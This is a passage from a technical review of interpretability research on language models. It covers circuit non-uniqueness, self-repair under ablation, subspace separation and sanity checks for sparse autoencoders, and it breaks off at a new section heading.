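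Small networks provide cleaner evidence because researchers can list every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks trained on logical functions. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

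### Different wiring, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence of tokens, then some distractors, then the start of the sequence again, and has to predict the sequence's next token. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

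Much of the circuits' apparent specialization by token frequency was noise from the search. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and different frequency bands gave different edges, but so did repeated runs within one band. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests showed that internal activations from different bands were also interchangeable.

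A null result like this could mean the tests were too weak to find a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task where one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorized answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the same pipeline detected the difference.

This study found much more shared structure between circuits than Chen and colleagues did. That is unsurprising, since ACDC is designed to preserve the full output distribution and nothing in the procedure favored circuits that differed from one another. According to both studies, different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

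Low overlap between the circuits of two tasks means little without knowing how much the circuits from two runs on the same task overlap. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.15 between the circuits of two grammar tasks, while Chen and colleagues' two ordinary runs on IOI overlapped by 0.185. The methods and models differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

Groups of neurons can also have substitutes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but a model has to identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and set their activations to the values they had on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models of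 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative, but the pattern makes sense because many different small changes can reverse a close decision. The result shows that separate subsets can each change an answer, which is weaker than showing that each one computes it.

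### Whether a mask finds a solution or builds one

Choosing which connections to delete is in effect a way of training the network. A learned mask has tens of thousands of switches to adjust, so the search might assemble a solution that the intact model doesn't use.

Drori tested this worry in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* had trained models with most of their weights at zero, then pruned them to find small circuits. Drori repeated this, but also pruned for a nonsense task in which the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, so the real skill was easier to extract, but the method also produced a circuit for a skill the model had no reason to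 have.

The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In one, a head that attended strongly to the name in the intact model attended evenly to everything in the pruned model. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning. Drori also pruned a model 100 times on a simplified version of IOI, using only prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits had learned a shortcut that the intact model wasn't relying on. They failed completely when the names had the same gender, while the intact model still gave the right answer an average probability of 81%.

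The normalization before the output may be part of the cause. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and normalization then scales up whatever is left, so a few small contributions can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its normal values, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalized better to the new prompts in one model but worse in another.

The models were small, and Drori mostly used zero ablation, so the results don't show that every learned mask is misleading. But Chen and colleagues' method has the same elements, and the three-edge circuit appears to rely on the same kind of evenly spread attention.

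An obvious control is to run the search on a network with random weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, trained masks to find parts of language models that predict the next token from the current one alone. They found such subnetworks even in untrained models, especially when they inserted trained token embeddings, though these subnetworks matched bigram predictions less closely than those in trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites similar findings for several other methods and argues that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from randomized networks. Chen and colleagues report no such control for their alternative circuits.

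Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same model is more common, but it tests something different. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that its circuits were much more faithful than random ones, even when the random ones contained up to 60% of the model. This rules out luck, but not the possibility that the search constructed the circuits rather than found them, because the random circuits were not optimized.

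Chang and Bergen did more to answer the objection. In Pythia 1B, their subnetwork contained 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. Removing it badly damaged the full model's predictions, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size and distribution had almost no effect. Their subnetwork also overlapped with one trained to imitate the whole model, sharing 15 times as many parameters as expected by chance. So even if masks can build such a subnetwork in an untrained model, this one contains parameters that the trained model depends on.

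In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher suggests a harder test. A search that always ablates everything outside the circuit can choose deletions whose errors happen to cancel. The researcher suggests requiring the circuit to work when random or deliberately chosen subsets of the rest of the model are ablated, so that a circuit that works only when all of the rest is ablated would fail.

### Many that work, and many in use

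Chen and colleagues' own ablations cast doubt on their conclusion that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation. When they removed one of the two IOI sets from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below chance, although 93% of the other set's edges were still in place. If the other set normally worked as an independent route, the model should often have succeeded without the first. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both sets, and the search favoured sets whose removal breaks the task, so these factors could also explain the failure. But the result fits at least as well with a single interdependent computation, from which a mask can isolate several subsets of edges that each perform the task.

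There is better evidence that models use different mechanisms for different examples of a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks, such as by changing the sentence structure or adding a third person to IOI. For each pair of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits passed in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one passed in 86 pairs, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other, and neither passed in seven.

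A single faithful circuit can hide this variety. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box, their search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task. So it can be wrong to speak of "the circuit for a task", either because many edge sets work for the same examples or because one edge set combines several mechanisms.

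Some localization claims still hold despite all this. If ablating five heads in the intact model ruins arithmetic but leaves other abilities unharmed, those heads matter for arithmetic, even if many other subgraphs could do it in isolation. Claims about what components do can also hold if they correctly predict the intact model's behaviour, as the account of IOI did with the repeated names. An inactive circuit is much weaker evidence that a behaviour is absent, since GPT-2 small could still pick the right name with all three of its name movers removed.

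## How other components compensate for damage

GPT-2 small can still predict the right name after its name mover heads are ablated, because other heads then contribute more to that prediction. This self-repair hides some of the damage, which makes ablation a less reliable way to locate a function.

### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit of the correct next token is also roughly a sum, with one term for each component. That term is the component's direct effect, which excludes its influence through later components. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components recompute their outputs.

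One might expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation removes the direct effect and may also deprive later components of something they need. In practice it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

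$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Suppose another head has a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair. Ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3, so a ranking by single ablations would put it above the first head, although its direct effect is smaller. If a helpful head has negative self-repair, ablating it also damages later components.

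The term covers damage inside the model. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) treats recovery from corrupted input text as a related but distinct problem.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of effect in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

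"The Hydra Effect" reports that after one attention layer was ablated, a single later attention layer often contributed more than before. For example, attention in layer 20 partly compensated for ablating attention in layer 18. Late MLP blocks, which tended to lower the logit of the intact model's top answer, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle layers. The attention response mattered more after ablations in early layers, while almost all the compensation for ablating layer 23 came from MLP blocks.

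Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes models to develop backup components, but that can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness, though they call this conjecture.

They also give two toy models that show why a null result from an ablation is ambiguous. In both, a component outputs *x* and a later one responds to it:

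- **Erasure:** the later component always outputs −*x*. The sum is zero with or without the ablation.
- **Self-repair:** the later component outputs nothing while *x* is present and supplies the missing value when it is absent. The sum is *x* with or without the ablation.

Ablating the earlier component does not change the output of either model, even though the component had no net influence on the output in the first model and produced the whole answer in the second.

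### Suppression, normalization and noise

The reduced opposition that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP blocks also occurs in attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, where it often prevents mistaken repetition. When the name movers are ablated, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the head suppresses it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which do not have large negative effects in the intact model.

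Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text rather than narrow tasks. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

Some of this repair needs no response from any head or neuron. It comes from the final normalization, which scales up whatever is left when the residual stream shrinks, as in Drori's pruned circuits. If the model divides the stream by *S* before the ablation and by a smaller number, *S′*, after it, and no other component changes, the logit changes by

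$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Without the 2% change in scale, it would have fallen by 0.5, more than twice as much.

In the small model Pythia-160M, resample ablation of one head shrank the normalization scale on 91% of the tokens where that head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they take the result as a sign that this compensation is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

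A researcher can also avoid the problem by removing normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) did this for every GPT-2 model with only a small loss in prediction quality. Direct effects can be calculated exactly in the resulting models.

Rushing and Nanda also identified a second mechanism, anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron in the last block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the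 tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in the intact model, later components already respond to an earlier component in proportion to its signal. On this account, ablating the earlier component changes its signal, and the response changes with it.

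In one experiment, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. This swap reverses the neurons' signal, so removing the signal would probably do less damage.

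If a core neuron's activation is *a* on a statement and *a′* on its partner, with midpoint *m*, then setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it.

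Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but a very large one when the two activations are close together. Resample ablation gives a random dose. This could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on data from those studies.

They then measured how much each later unit *r* (usually a neuron) contributed to the right verdict at different doses, and fitted a straight line:

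$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here own*ᵣ* is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons' signal, and γ*ᵣ* is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Units with a negative γ are counterweights, and those with a positive γ are relays. One Mistral neuron has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It lowers the preference for the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the dose is 0. The neuron opposes the right verdict less after the ablation, which can look like a repair of 0.40. A backup unit that switched on when the signal fell below some threshold would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

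Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model. The units showed the same response in the models' base versions, so instruction tuning did not create it.

Ahmad and colleagues call this line a "law", which is a little strong. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the intermediate doses better than the fitted line did, so the true relationship is smooth but slightly curved. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off. They studied one task at one token position, and chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

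Ahmad and colleagues found similar results in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit when they varied the dose of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes, including five that Ahmad and colleagues class as backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

But a unit with a negative slope can still support the right answer overall. One unit in a Mistral attention head has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it more when the core signal weakens. A backup that comes into use gradually would behave the same way. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show that every counterweight compensates by opposing the right answer less.

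### Why the estimates for normalization differ

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the repair they examined, far less than the 30% in Rushing and Nanda's earlier study, but the two figures measure different things. The 30% is the share of an ablated head's direct effect that rescaling the whole logit makes up for, while the 4.5% is an upper limit on how much of the change in a single later neuron's contribution comes from rescaling that contribution.

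In the Llama results, this rescaling is negligible for a later neuron but not for the output. On true statements, reversing the core neuron's signal amplified the final stream by 2.3%. The later neuron contributed −0.04 in the intact model, so the rescaling accounts for only −0.001, compared with the neuron's total change of +0.06. At the output, the intact model's preference for the right verdict was 3.60, and 2.3% of that is about 0.08, which is larger than the neuron's total change.

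The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shrinks the stream, while replacing it with a value from the opposite statement adds a different signal and can enlarge the stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate does not apply to deletions. Both figures can therefore be right, and researchers who delete components still need to control for normalization.

### Searching again after the damage

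If a backup does little in the intact model, ablating it alone will not reveal it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore remove the known main heads first and test every other head both before and after the removal. Each head's score is

$$\text{score}(u)=\text{size of effect with main heads removed}-\text{size of effect with them present}$$

where the effect is the change in the model's output when head *u* is ablated. A backup whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.5. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, and so does an irrelevant head.

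Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers. Ablating the three main name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They measured the method's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

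| How heads are ranked | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |
| The same, with normalization held fixed | 0.98 |

General damage doesn't explain the result. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause about as much damage at similar depths, the AUC was only 0.40. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied a lot.

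The method needs a known set of main heads to start from, so it can extend a circuit but not find one. Evidence beyond this well-studied case is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores' rank correlation with measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose completed a circuit for copying repeated sequences better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger comparison, the model's next most typical copying heads, in only five of the eight.

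### Spare copies or released opposition

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, the pair's net contribution. No other part of the model has taken over the head's function, and the head's direct effect of 1.0 overstates its influence.

Now suppose a second head contributes nothing until the first is ablated, then adds 0.7. The ablation again causes a net drop of 0.3 and the self-repair is again 0.7, but this time the model has a second head that can replace most of the first head's contribution.

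Conditional co-ablation would distinguish the two cases, but holding the later component at its normal output would not, because the loss would become 1.0 in both. Once the first head is removed, the neuron's effect shrinks from 0.7 to zero, while the second head's effect grows from zero to 0.7. The high scores of the IOI backups therefore suggest that they provide real spare capacity, even if they come into use gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues' lines indicate. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too, which further supports this interpretation.

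Both kinds of compensation can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads like 10.7, 0.51 from a net increase across all other heads and MLP blocks, and 0.14 from normalization. The 0.51 may include anti-erasure by MLP neurons, and it is an upper estimate of the net help from spare capacity only if no other component increased its opposition. The split between spare copies and released opposition is therefore uncertain.

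Spare copies are a more serious problem for localization than released opposition. Released opposition can make a component look less important than its direct effect suggests, but it does not give the function a second location. With spare copies, disabling the heads that single ablations identify may leave the ability largely intact. When a behaviour survives an ablation, another search is therefore needed with the first set of components removed.

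## How the answer depends on the choice of coordinates

Nearly all the ablations so far removed heads, neurons or layers, which are built-in parts of a network. But training doesn't force a network to keep its computations inside those parts. A function can involve every neuron in a layer and still use a subspace, meaning a few directions in activation space, that no other function depends on. Such a function would look distributed in an ablation that zeroes neurons but localized in one that removes its directions.

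The simplest example has two signals, *a* and *b*, and two neurons. Neuron 1 carries *a* − *b* and neuron 2 carries *a* + *b*. Later layers can recover *a* as half the sum of the two neurons and *b* as half of neuron 2 minus neuron 1. If a researcher zeroes neuron 1, both calculations return (*a* + *b*)/2, so both signals are damaged equally. Zeroing neuron 2 damages them just as much. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each signal on its own axis, and the researcher can then remove *a* without affecting *b*.

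### Three features on two neurons

Rotation only helps if there are enough directions to go round. In superposition there aren't, because a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how very small trained networks do this. In one arrangement, three features share two neurons by pointing to the corners of a triangle:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
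|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. When only A is on, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which become zero. When A and B are both on, the reading for each is 0.5. When all three are on, their contributions cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

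In this example, two neurons represent three features, A, B and C. Zeroing neuron 1 deletes A and lowers B and C to 0.75 of their original strength. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes. Even removing exactly one feature's direction weakens the other two by a quarter, so superposition limits how selectively ablating a direction can remove a feature.

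Each feature in the triangle gets two thirds of a dimension. The toy networks also formed opposite pairs, with half a dimension per feature, and pentagons, with two fifths. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the shapes depend on the training objective and the data. It also cites evidence that some quantities in real language models vary along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions, so a single direction is not always the right unit either.

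### Looking for separate subspaces

Saha and colleagues built a test for whether two functions have separate subspaces. They multiply a layer's activation vector **h** by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Q\mathbf{h}=[\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. They tried three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

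1. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if the two functions use different neurons.
2. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes, so it succeeds if the functions use subspaces at right angles to each other.
3. A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate subspaces that meet at other angles.

Suppose neuron 1 carries *a* + 0.6*b* and neuron 2 carries 0.8*b*. The directions for *a* and *b* are not at right angles, so zeroing neuron 2 leaves 0.6*b* in neuron 1. The skewed coordinates *n*₁ − 0.75*n*₂ and 1.25*n*₂ recover *a* and *b* exactly. The bound limits how much more the coordinate map can stretch one direction than another. Without it, the map could magnify a tiny difference between two nearly identical subspaces until they counted as separate.

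The first experiments used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and are much simpler than transformers. Each had 256 neurons and was trained on 11 short tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues trained *Q* so that linear readouts from **z**<sub>A</sub> and **z**<sub>B</sub> could produce the right outputs for tasks A and B, respectively. They then ran the network on 500 new trials per task, setting one block to zero at every step and converting back to neuron activity with *Q*⁻¹. Because *Q* was trained to make each block sufficient for its task, selective damage from an ablation is extra evidence, but it isn't fully independent, since they used an estimate of selective damage to choose among saved versions of each map.

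Two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, had nothing in common. In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating the neurons most specific to each task gave a score of 0.00 on the double-dissociation index described earlier, and the best reordering found gave 0.08. A rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a linear map raised it to 0.47. In networks with the softplus activation function, the score was already 0.59 with neurons, and it rose to 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. Every rotation is also a linear map, so a perfect search would score at least as high with a linear map as with a rotation. Differences of a few hundredths are probably noise from the search.

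In a second experiment, networks received moving coloured stimuli and had to identify either the motion or the colour. Rotation failed to separate the two functions, and only a linear map did, with a score of about 0.28. Ablating the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, about chance, but colour accuracy only to 84%. Ablating the colour subspace did roughly the reverse. Ablating the leftover block lowered both to about 72%, so the two functions also depended on shared machinery.

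In the same networks, a readable direction could be misleading. One direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well, explaining 77% of its variance, and another did the same for colour, but ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The score for the linear map levelled off only when each subspace had 15 to 20 dimensions.

Fifteen of 256 dimensions are a small part of the space, but they are not a small part of the network in the way five heads are. Specifying 15 directions takes 3,840 numbers, and removing those directions can change the activation of every neuron.

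### Whether the map creates the separation

For 256 neurons, the map is a matrix with 65,536 adjustable numbers. If learned masks can assemble circuits that the intact model doesn't use, a map this flexible might also find separate subspaces in a network that has none. Testing on new trials guards against a map that merely fits its training examples, but a baseline is needed to show how often an arbitrary map would pass.

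Saha and colleagues ran several controls, and the method scored low on them, as it should. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average in this comparison. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010. They also tried pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best score for any such pair was 0.052, even after they picked the most favourable settings.

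This is a good answer for the recurrent networks. In image models, where Saha and colleagues separated a picture's content from its artistic style, shuffling the labels also reduced the results to about chance. But the bound on stretching was loose there, and some of the maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

The study's evidence that syntax and semantics dissociate in language models comes from retrieval, although its abstract says they "dissociate under subspace ablation". The study did not test whether removing the syntax subspace makes a model's grammar worse while preserving its grasp of meaning.

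Instead, Saha and colleagues took the activations from a late layer, averaged them over all the tokens in a sentence, and trained a map on 3,900 sentences. The training pulled sentences with the same meaning together in one subspace, and sentences with the same grammatical structure together in the other. They then tested it on 627 new sentences. In the meaning test, each sentence had one paraphrase hidden among 70 sentences with the same structure but different words. In the syntax test, it had one sentence with the same structure hidden among 70 paraphrases. The score for meaning is

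$$\frac{\text{success of the meaning subspace}-\text{success of the syntax subspace}}{\text{success of the meaning subspace}}$$

and the score for syntax swaps the two subspaces. These are the scores when only the nearest sentence counts:

| Model | Test | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
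| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.79 means that the syntax subspace found the paraphrase about a fifth as often as the meaning subspace did. The score is relative, so success rates of 90% and 19% would give the same score as 9% and 1.9%. Paraphrases also tend to share words, as Saha and colleagues point out, so part of the "meaning" subspace may track vocabulary. Shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the syntax result because the matching sentences had few words in common.

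These results are fairly good evidence that information about syntax and meaning lies in different directions, and that no division of the neurons separates the two as well as those directions do. This is representational localization, but whether the models also use the two subspaces separately is an open question. The models don't compute with the averaged sentence vector, so an ablation would have to target the individual token positions. The controls with random maps and shuffled labels also come from the recurrent networks and the image models, not from these three models.

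### Directions inside a head

Another approach takes the directions from the weights. Any matrix *W* is a sum of simple pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the input points along **v***ₖ*, multiplies that by a strength σ*ₖ*, and writes the result along **u***ₖ*. The **v** directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the **u** directions. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that determines where a head attends has 64 such pieces.

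Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave every piece in GPT-2 small a switch between 0 and 1. They trained the switches to reproduce the model's predictions with as many pieces off as possible. Most of the suppressed pieces received activations from an altered prompt. On the task of picking the right name (IOI), keeping about 9% of the pieces lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", keeping about 3% lowered it from 77% to 75%.

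Head 9.6, one of the name movers, contains several directions that respond to different things. One separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds strongly to names wherever they occur, and often more strongly to a name's first mention. The strongest direction responds to the first token of any text, 20 to 25 times as much as to later tokens. So "name mover" describes only part of what the head carries, and zeroing the whole head removes all of it.

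The evidence for these roles is mostly what activates each direction, which doesn't show that the model uses it. But in a causal test on pronouns, rescaling the directions linked to "he" and "she" reliably flipped which pronoun the model predicted. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also found that their selected pieces reproduced the model's predictions much better than random pieces or the strongest ones. Like the earlier comparisons with random circuits, though, this comparison doesn't rule out that the switches built part of the solution.

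Singular directions are at right angles to each other, so there can be no more of them than the matrix has dimensions. For the triangle of features, the method would return two directions, and at least two of the three features would match neither.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that limit. An SAE is a small second network that learns its own list of directions **d***ⱼ*, usually many times more than the layer has dimensions, and rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few of them:

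$$\mathbf{x}\approx\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

Here **b** is a constant, and *zⱼ* is how strongly feature *j* is active. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the *zⱼ* to zero. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. In the triangle example, an SAE with three directions could recover A, B and C.

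It is much less clear whether SAEs find a model's real features in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of directions. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these matched only three.

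In the more realistic case where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

For real models there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In the mildest handicap, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On a layer of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs on three standard tests:

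- **Interpretability:** given a written description of a feature, a language model predicts which texts activate it. The baselines scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs 0.90.
- **Probing:** a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
- **Editing:** swapping features should change one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave others alone. The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

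These numbers are slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times its length, pointing in any perpendicular direction. Learning the directions also does help. When Korznikov and colleagues froze them completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, and the explained variance in one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But completely random directions did as well as learned ones on probing in at least one setting (0.70 each), presumably because a list of 73,728 directions will contain some that match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

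*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well on interpretability as features from the trained models. These scores must therefore partly reflect patterns in the text.

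Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens a feature responds to. In trained models, this variety increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, later features still responded mostly to one token or a few. A claim that some function is localized in an SAE feature is therefore more convincing if the feature responds to the same idea in different words, and if intervening on it has a larger effect than intervening on a feature from a random baseline.

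### Decomposing the weights themselves

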